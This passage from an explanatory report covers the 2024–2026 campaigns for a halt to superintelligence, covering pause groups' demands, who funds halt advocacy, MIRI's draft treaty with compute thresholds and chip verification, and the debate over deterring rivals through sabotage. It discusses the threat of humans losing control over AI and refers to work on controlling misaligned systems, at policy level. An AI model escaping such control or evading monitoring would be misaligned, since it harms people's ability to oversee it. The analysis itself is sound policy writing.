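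In 2025 ControlAI turned the plan into a lobbying campaign. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence at home and then build support for a treaty. Staff wrote to British lawmakers without an introduction, met those who agreed, and told them directly about the risk of extinction. ControlAI (2026) reports that by January 2026 more than 110 lawmakers, about half of those it had briefed, had supported the campaign. This is good evidence against the fear of Duleba's advisers that blunt talk about extinction would put politicians off. It is weaker evidence of support for a halt, because lawmakers can recognize the danger and back binding regulation of the most powerful systems, as these did, without wanting a ban.

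### Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI forbids.

Stop AI's main tactic was to block OpenAI's doors. Before a sit-in in October 2024, the group said that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. One of its organizers claimed less in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), writing that a small group could be a nuisance to the company and attract attention, but that many communities would have to act together to stop AI. Fox LA reported that police arrested three people for trespassing at a later protest.

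Stop AI's written plan is to recruit 3.5 percent of the population, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. It takes that threshold from research on peaceful movements that overthrew governments. The group wants to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. The research concerned who holds power in one country, so it offers little evidence about whether protesters could stop a technology in several.

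Stop AI demands much more than the other groups. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies that make them, and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It also wants them to immediately destroy any neural network trained with more than 10^25 operations, and later phase out those trained with more than 10^12. Stop AI compares the second limit to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and ran at 80 trillion operations a second. But the limit applies to total operations, not speed, and Watson would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. The lower limit would forbid nearly all modern machine learning, although the group says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI.

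In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. PauseAI condemned violence.

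### The demands side by side

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it | Does it ask companies to stop unilaterally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, as drafted by Scher and colleagues | Progress toward superintelligence, through limits on training and research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Development can proceed safely | No, it wants an international agreement |
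| PauseAI | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | An international agency under a UN treaty | People know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | No, but it urges individual countries to start now |
| PauseAI US, as Elmore described it to The Inside View | Development of AI more advanced than in early 2024 | Governments, ideally under a treaty | Safety is solved | No, governments should order the stop |
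| ControlAI, in *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and precursors such as AI that improves AI | National regulators, then international institutions | At least 20 years pass and scientists can keep advanced AI under human control | No, it wants a coordinated stop |
| Stop AI | All work on general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, and use of existing ones | Governments, starting with the United States | Nothing | It wants the US government to shut them down before other countries agree |

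MIRI and PauseAI disagree somewhat about whether one country should go first. PauseAI thinks the United States, or even California, should pause now, although it doubts that any country would hold back for long if others did not. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls a ban in only one country "not useful". One reader called this too defeatist, arguing that an American slowdown of a few months to a year at the right moment could greatly reduce the risk. The page's designer agreed that "not very useful" would be more accurate, but thought a national ban would be harder to win support for than a global one because it would look like giving up the country's lead.

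### Who does what

In her 2024 strategy for MIRI, Duleba left protests to others because protesting did not suit the institute's strengths. She was encouraged by their progress, and some of her colleagues joined protests in their own time. MIRI gave campaigners arguments to use, and they helped MIRI reach people. In September 2025, PauseAI's British chapter and ControlAI organized an unofficial launch party in London for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. ControlAI also credits its own lobbying for a series of hearings at the Canadian Parliament in which Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified alongside Miotti and Leahy.

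MIRI's volunteer page lists PauseAI and ControlAI, but not Stop AI, among organizations "doing similar work". The list also includes METR, whose staff promoted the conditional pauses that MIRI considers inadequate, so being listed does not mean that a group shares MIRI's demand.

MIRI has since moved toward organizing a protest itself. Its march in Washington, for a treaty banning superintelligence, will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge to join, because a small march can send the wrong message, according to the march page. By May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged. The page's designer, who was not speaking for MIRI, wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* that a pledge of this kind takes little effort, and that MIRI might or might not promote the march seriously later.

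Elmore, by contrast, supports small protests. All her organizing started small and grew, and she thinks that people who fear low turnout never begin. A reader of the designer's post also argued for starting smaller, citing the 2011 Moscow election protests, where a large first rally drew people to a larger second one. The designer answered that recruiting 10,000 marchers would take about as much work as recruiting 100,000, and that famous supporters would do such a favor only once. The first Moscow rally also had at least 50,000 people, which makes it weaker evidence for starting small. But the total of 1,056 pledges suggests that a march of 100,000 will not happen without the kind of recruiting PauseAI does. As of February 2026, one reader could find no sign that the two organizations were coordinating on it.

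### Never, or not until it is safe

Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it believes no experiment could show that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever. MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually. PauseAI's position is between these two. It would allow stronger systems once they are safe and under democratic control, but never if alignment proves impossible. Elmore likewise said that if a fifty-year pause brought no progress, people should probably give up on building such systems.

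In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers had taken it to mean that the safety problem would be solved quickly. PauseAI said its position had not changed, but the new wording is closer to MIRI's call for a halt of unknown length.

One participant in an online discussion argued that these differences are moot until there is a moratorium, because both sides want that first and, if safe superintelligence turns out to be impossible, will want the same thing afterward too. This is right about the decision to stop, but some of the differences would matter from the first day. Stop AI would destroy models that MIRI would let people keep using. It also wants a new American agency to employ only people who believe that controlling superhuman AI is impossible, which would exclude anyone who shares MIRI's hope of building it safely one day.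 A treaty also needs terms on when it ends, and these could decide whether people who want the benefits of advanced AI will support it.

### Extinction, other harms and public consent

ControlAI's argument is the closest to MIRI's. ControlAI holds that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, that building it anywhere could cause human extinction, and that governments must therefore prevent it everywhere. It says "could" where MIRI says "would", so a person can accept its case while thinking extinction is unlikely. Like MIRI, PauseAI distrusts relying on tests to catch a dangerous model, and its chief executive since late 2025, Maxime Fournes, thinks superintelligence would most likely kill everyone.

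PauseAI also wants to stop because a superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to control. That reason would still apply if researchers solved alignment, so it may persuade people like Belrose who expect alignment to be fairly easy. The group recommends banning training on copyrighted material, both to protect creators and to slow development.

An organizer of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group accepts members who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they support its solution (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 2025). In the same article, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, warned that people who understand the issue poorly would overwhelm such an alliance, and cited the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. A broad coalition could also split if lawmakers offered to protect jobs or copyright but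 let frontier development continue. MIRI keeps its focus on the risk of extinction to prevent that kind of bargain, but loses people who find extinction far-fetched.

Stop AI bases its case most on other harms, including unemployment, deepfakes and damage to democracy. It also claims to carry out the will of the people, citing a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. The poll supports the aim that all four groups share with MIRI, which is to prevent superintelligence at least for now, but it does not show that the public wants to destroy existing chatbots or ban AI-generated text.

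## 2024 to 2026: Which funders paid for halt advocacy

MIRI and the pause groups are funded by donations. MIRI's largest institutional donor has been Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. But Open Philanthropy's large grants to MIRI were for research and were made before MIRI asked any government to halt AI.

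### Grants for research, 2016 to 2020

The first grant, of $500,000 in 2016, followed an unusually thorough review. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed five recent results that MIRI had picked. The advisers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later took the opposite side from MIRI on conditional pauses. The advisers judged the whole output comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion.

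Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year. It gave the smaller sum partly because MIRI had worked on alignment when almost nobody else did, and partly because it wanted some people in the field to focus on how standard approaches could fail. Seven years before Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, it also complained about MIRI's "undiplomatic" way of communicating, which it believed had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

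A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase mainly to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research, but it now saw a real chance that the work would turn out to be extremely valuable. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years. MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, in April 2020. Together with the remainder of the 2019 grant, it covered about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

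These four grants total $14.6 million. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts Open Philanthropy's lifetime total at $15.9 million as of April 2026, so any later grants must have been small. The dates don't support the conclusion that Open Philanthropy dropped MIRI for demanding a halt. The last large grant was meant to cover 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was already cutting back its research, and MIRI didn't need to raise more money for several years afterward.

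### MIRI's search for new donors

In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy work. It thought the new program might be easier to fund, since the case for a halt is simpler and less technical than the case for its research. If not, it would have to scale back its plans drastically. MIRI had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. When a reader complained that the update barely mentioned MIRI's work that year, a staff member replied that most of the effort had gone into hiring and preparing longer projects, and that donors could reasonably wait.

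In December 2025, MIRI launched its first fundraiser in six years. It set a goal of $6 million, which would bring its reserves back to two years' spending at a projected $8 million a year (MIRI, 2025). It planned to spend about $3.2 million a year on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which by then was largely governance work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations.

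The fundraiser fell short of its goal, although it was the most successful in MIRI's history. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 in direct donations from about 350 people. With the match of about $1.6 million, the total was $3,409,437, or 57 percent of the target. About 155 of the donors had given before, and they provided 62 percent of the direct donations. This partly answers MIRI's question, since some of its earlier supporters did follow it into advocacy. MIRI did not report how many past donors did not give.

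Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the fundraiser's goal, and soon afterward Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI mentioned no conditions on either gift. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy, and it came when MIRI was bluntly calling for a worldwide halt. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

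MIRI now has enough money to fund its campaign for the next few years. But two people gave nearly four-fifths of the $16.3 million it raised that winter, so its finances are better evidence of those two donors' views than of how donors in general regard a halt.

### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has increased its spending on AI safety very quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals cover technical research, security, and recruiting and training people for the field, so they do not measure its spending on policy.

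Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about ten times everything MIRI has received from Open Philanthropy. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, got more than $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million for three. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. MIRI also worries that time is short, but concludes that this is a reason not to rely on research.

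It is harder to say what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) thinks of campaigns for a halt. In 2025, a former employee of an advocacy group looked through funders' published grants and found that Open Philanthropy had recommended only one to an American organization set up mainly for lobbying. The recipient, Americans for Responsible Innovation, does not campaign for a pause. But funders do not publish every grant, and they may be especially likely to leave out political ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, also warned against reading too much into refusals. He wrote that the funder declined most proposals, for many different reasons, often because another donor was a better fit, and that most guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong.

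Writing for himself and not for the funder, Muehlhauser said that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he was less sure once he took other people's views into account. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about a future technology that nobody understands well, and much less over what they felt able to say in public. This answers Gretta Duleba's complaint about watered-down views, at least in his case.

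He also wanted people who believed superintelligence would kill everyone to argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because he saw the lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far to dozens of people who had worked for years out of public view. His examples included export controls on chips, the companies' scaling policies, and the European Union's draft code of practice for AI developers. Someone with these views could welcome MIRI's campaign and still expect a grant to do more good elsewhere.

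### Whether concern for reputation limited grants

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, gave a less charitable explanation in Aceso Under Glass' podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka said that even a good project with little reputational risk might not get funded unless the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

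*Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* admits that it is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response. Habryka also has a stake, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of Lightcone's programs.

Habryka had made a broader version of the charge in 2024. He listed MIRI among many organizations that could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, and wrote that the funder's grantees had to avoid saying anything strange or controversial. He called this speculation based on what he had heard, but was confident about the general trend. Another critic, more tolerant than Habryka of funders playing politics, made an accusation more closely related to a halt. This critic said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the danger plainly to policymakers, on the grounds that the people involved were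 too inexperienced and might do harm. The critic did not name these efforts, and thought the funder had become less obstructive over time.

Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed some of this. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. The areas readers could identify included the welfare of insects and wild animals and the moral status of digital minds, but not campaigning for a halt. Moskovitz agreed that he had considered the effects on his reputation, but objected when people treated this as his only reason. He explained that every area he funded took some of his time and attention, and that he resented this more where he lacked conviction. When Habryka told him that his decisions had made other people afraid to speak or act, he took Habryka's word for it, said he had not intended this,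 and offered to try to reduce the effect.

Muehlhauser disputed the idea that grantees had to keep quiet. Several of them regularly criticized the leading AI companies, and he wished it happened more often. He said that frontier companies were creating enormous risks and that groups his team supported had proposed regulations that nearly all of those companies opposed. He confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but thought Habryka had exaggerated how much it had declined. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider more of this work case by case.

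Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about how much Good Ventures' preferences mattered. Muehlhauser pointed out that his colleagues advised more than twenty other philanthropists and could send them proposals that didn't suit Good Ventures. Habryka answered that Good Ventures accounted for about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, and that the other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, including for his own team. Habryka then conceded that it might be substantially lower in AI governance and policy, the area that would include a grant for halt advocacy.

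Moskovitz's concern for his reputation affected some grants, but nobody has shown that it kept money from MIRI or the pause groups. His $10 million gift to MIRI is the best evidence that it didn't, since a donor anxious to avoid association with controversial people would be unlikely to give so much or let MIRI announce it under his name. But he made the gift in 2026, and he may have been more cautious in the years Habryka was describing. He may also feel freer when he gives directly than when a grant would appear to represent a large institution's views. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, still considers reputation. "Being weird is a cost", he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but he thought supporting unpopular causes with a strong ethical case was a proper role for philanthropy.

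Some readers suspected a financial motive instead. One noted that Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky, a former leader of Open Philanthropy, would gain if certain AI companies did well, and wondered whether this had made the funder reluctant to pay for pressure on them. The reader soon added that neither man seemed greedy, and that a subtler bias was more likely, in which an institution hires people who sincerely share its leaders' outlook. This is hard to test, because an institution with that bias would make the same grants as an unbiased one that had concluded that companies can behave responsibly.

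The suspicion may grow as the donors change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their employees rich. Smith reports that Anthropic's executives favor Coefficient Giving and that it will probably distribute much of their money. Berger denied that Coefficient Giving was "the Anthropic Foundation". Halt campaigners still have reason to watch where the donations go, because MIRI wants to stop the work that would fund them.

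### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's record on advocacy

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller than Coefficient Giving but has paid for more open advocacy. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended that year on behalf of Jaan Tallinn. MIRI's grant of $1,607,000 was the third largest on the list. It was for general support, so MIRI can spend it on campaigning.

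SFF divides its evaluators into tracks, and each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were two of the six evaluators on the main track, an apparent conflict of interest, but that track contributed only $46,000 to MIRI's recommendation. The other $1,561,000 came from a separate freedom track, on which neither of them sat. The system also favors organizations that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. MIRI's grant could therefore reflect the enthusiasm of one or two people, and it doesn't mean that SFF's evaluators generally support a halt.

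SFF's 2025 list suggests that it did not generally refuse to fund advocacy. Besides funding for MIRI, SFF recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, both of which lobby American lawmakers. It also supported Secure AI Project, which promotes safety bills in state legislatures. These three groups ask for much less than a halt, but MIRI demands one, so SFF also had no rule against funding groups that do.

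Pause groups have had mixed success with SFF. PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI are missing from its 2025 list of recommendations, but SFF left some recommendations off the list. A reader discussing SFF's record in 2025 wrote that it had funded PauseAI. PauseAI US appealed for money on the crowdfunding site Manifund under the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!" It evidently expected more than it got, but the result could reflect doubts about the group's plans or management as easily as doubts about a pause. PauseAI US was still looking for money in 2025, by which time it had more than 15 local groups and its members had met policymakers over 100 times.

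### The Center for AI Policy and the fear of a backlash

The Center for AI Policy is the clearest case of an outspoken group that ran out of money. It lobbied the US Congress for about two years, spoke frankly about catastrophe, and wanted a licensing system for powerful AI. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025. SFF had supported it more than once, but the other large funders in AI safety apparently had not.

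A former employee of the center first blamed funders for being opposed to advocacy, then revised that view after talking to people who knew how funders had decided. Several of them pointed to the center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and staff disagreements about direction contributed to the early departure of two founding members. Nobody the former employee spoke to thought the center had done harm. The former employee still believed that funders held lobbying groups to too high a standard. The center's closure is weak evidence for this, because a funder with no prejudice against advocacy might also have turned the center down.

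The overall figures are better evidence that advocacy gets little money. The former employee estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent. This was a rough guess because many grants are private, and the plausible range was 1 to 15 percent. AI governance also had at least three researchers for every advocate.

American tax law explains part of the gap. Donors cannot deduct gifts to organizations that exist mainly to lobby, many foundations cannot give to them at all, and a charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax status. A funder can therefore have good legal reasons to fund research instead, whatever it thinks about a pause. The former employee saw this as an opportunity for individual donors, who face fewer of these restrictions.

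Funders also worry that advocacy can backfire. A failed research project usually wastes money and time, but a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan cause that half of Congress opposes on principle, or get a badly designed law passed. Congress rarely repeals federal laws outright, so a bad one could last for decades. Some funders also fear that a weak group will use up the little time congressional aides have for AI, leaving less for a better group.

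The former employee took the danger of polarization seriously but thought funders were wrong to assume that AI would stay out of party politics if safety advocates did. AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and companies were lobbying for their own interests. The center had tried to limit the danger by working with both Republicans and Democrats, and a law could also be written to expire unless Congress renewed it. As for aides' time, the former employee argued that a good meeting tends to make a politician more interested in the next one, and pointed out that a congressman who attended the center's demonstration of AI risks later went to other AI safety events.

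How much the risk of a backlash should count against the campaign depends on what would happen without it. People who agree with MIRI that alignment research and modest regulation won't be enough to prevent a catastrophe have less to lose if the campaign makes politicians hostile to both, so they will accept a bigger chance of failure than people who expect those efforts to work. Even on MIRI's view, a badly run campaign could do serious damage, because a worldwide halt would need support from both American parties and would have to survive changes of government.

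## 2025: How policy institutes answered MIRI's draft agreement

A worldwide halt would also need an agreement that governments could sign and a way to catch those that cheated. MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for negotiators to rework, and warn that many of its numbers are guesses. Most of the outside arguments discussed below came earlier, in a debate about whether countries could restrain one another by threatening sabotage, so they apply more to the idea of a halt than to the draft's wording.

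### What the draft would forbid and allow

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development happens there and no agreement would work without both. They would be the first members of its executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would run the agreement from day to day. Its director could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

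Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict AI systems according to what they can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft counts the arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

- Up to 10^22 operations, anyone may train a system without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
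- Above 10^24, training is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- Developers may not use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

These limits would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The protest group PauseAI proposes a looser limit of 10^25 operations, though it would also stop smaller runs that seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

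To keep companies from secretly exceeding the cap on operations, the draft agreement would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. At a realistic speed of about 10^15 operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the higher limit of 10^24. A data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the higher limit in under three hours.

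Better algorithms would eventually make these limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10^24 operations now would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research into better ways of training general-purpose systems, training them across scattered sites, and making AI chips faster or more efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a halt would fail without the ban.

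People could still use existing chatbots and develop AI for specific purposes, such as discovering drugs or driving cars, and manufacturers could keep producing AI chips under supervision.

Unlike Duleba and Bourgon, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending the halt, including a several-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build one. Governments could still disagree about whether the record was good enough.

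### How rivals would check on each other

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's claim that it had halted frontier AI development. Each government would make owners report large clusters and compare the reports with chip makers' sales records. Foreign intelligence agencies could search satellite images for the power lines and waste heat of undeclared data centers.

Inspectors at declared sites would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to permitted work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

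Research is harder to monitor than chips because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor many of them.

They acknowledge gaps in verification. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Chips that could reliably report their own use might take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need to be on site at first.

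The voting rules are another problem. A government that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection within 24 hours, but the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Each could still spy on the other, and would probably take a refusal as a sign of guilt.

Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME had already proposed airstrikes, and the draft adds rules against using them to seize territory or overthrow a government. A country leaving the agreement would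 have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They therefore outline a path in which the United States and China first make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate the ban. They believe the full agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it immediately, but that delay would weaken it because governments could build secret data centers in the meantime. Once an AI system could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to police how people used existing systems, which is more intrusive than policing training.

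### The alternatives MIRI's team considered

Six months before the draft, two members of the same team compared a halt with other ways governments might handle advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described four scenarios and listed about 400 related research questions. In the first scenario, governments build an off-switch and eventually use it to halt frontier development. In the second, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses its lead to control AI everywhere else. In the third, private companies continue much as they do now, under light regulation. In the fourth, countries threaten sabotage to hold back one another's AI development.

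They rated each scenario for four dangers. Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

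The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback, but the ratings favor the halt because they do not account for how unlikely it is. The table is therefore better evidence of what MIRI's team wants governments to achieve than of where a campaigner's effort would do the most good. Someone who thought a halt had a 2 percent chance of happening could accept every rating and still work on making light regulation safer.

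The pair consider the other three scenarios reckless. They object to the national project mainly because its leaders would need to stay ahead of China, avoid war and keep control of a rapidly self-improving system, all at once. They also doubt that light regulation can last, because governments will want more control once private companies' systems affect national security.

### Stopping rivals by threatening sabotage

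The best-known version of the fourth scenario appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. They argued that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals because it could dominate them if it succeeded and endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. If every country expected this, none would try to build superintelligence first. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

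Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted countries to keep competing in military and economic uses of AI rather than halt its development, while keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists. They thought voluntary pauses by companies would not stop governments from seeking military dominance through AI.

David Abecassis of MIRI, writing for himself, answered a month later in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He agreed that countries would act if a rival were building superintelligence, but doubted that threats of sabotage would deter the rival. Deterrence works only if a government knows which action will bring a response and its rival can see that action in time. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Abecassis thought this was far too late, because such a project might reach superintelligence before anyone could react.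 A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Abecassis also doubted that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if someone corrupts the model, they can return to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down.

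A simple calculation shows why a delay may not be enough. Suppose a government values winning the race at V and thinks sabotage will stop it with probability p. If it races, it can expect to gain (1 − p)V, minus losses c from damage and wasted effort. If it gives up, it gains nothing, so racing is worthwhile whenever (1 − p)V is greater than c. Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, a ruthless government could value the remaining chance of lasting dominance more than several ruined data centers. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made the related objection that a country loses its program just as surely by giving it up as by having a rival destroy it. A rival could raise c by attacking targets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis pointed out that this would make war more likely.

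In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that threats can be useful even if they do not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They expected fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also denied that deterrence needs an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack.

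Wildeford and Delaney, analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, held views closer to Abecassis's. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, where a launch is unmistakable and a counterattack is almost certain to do terrible damage. They added that China might not dare to attack American data centers, because the United States had warned in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

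In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, writing in a personal capacity, estimated in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent, which is too low to rely on but high enough for governments to prepare for, especially since a failure could mean war between nuclear powers.

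The two camps were closer than this exchange suggests. Abecassis wanted to keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of large data centers, which rivals can see. MIRI's draft does much the same, backing its rules with the threat of force. They differ mainly in what leaders have to believe. Under MAIM, a government may regard superintelligence as a prize and refrain from building it only because it fears its rivals. MIRI counts on governments seeing superintelligence as a threat to their own people. That would make V negative and give them a reason to stop even if nobody threatened them.

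### Whether a halt would be desirable

Some objections would apply even to a halt that worked perfectly. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that if the United States agreed to hold back, it might lose the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They considered the question open and did not say the United States should race. Scher and colleagues conceded that their agreement would give up the American lead, but thought racing would be more dangerous.

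They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, a version of Belrose's fear that enforcing a pause would lead to tyranny. They reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, whereas several countries would share the agreement's powers. The reply assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts, so it is aimed at people like Belrose, who expect alignment to succeed. It gives them a reason to worry about the present course too, but it does not show that the halt would be safer. Barnett and Scher themselves rated the halt's risk of lock-in as medium.

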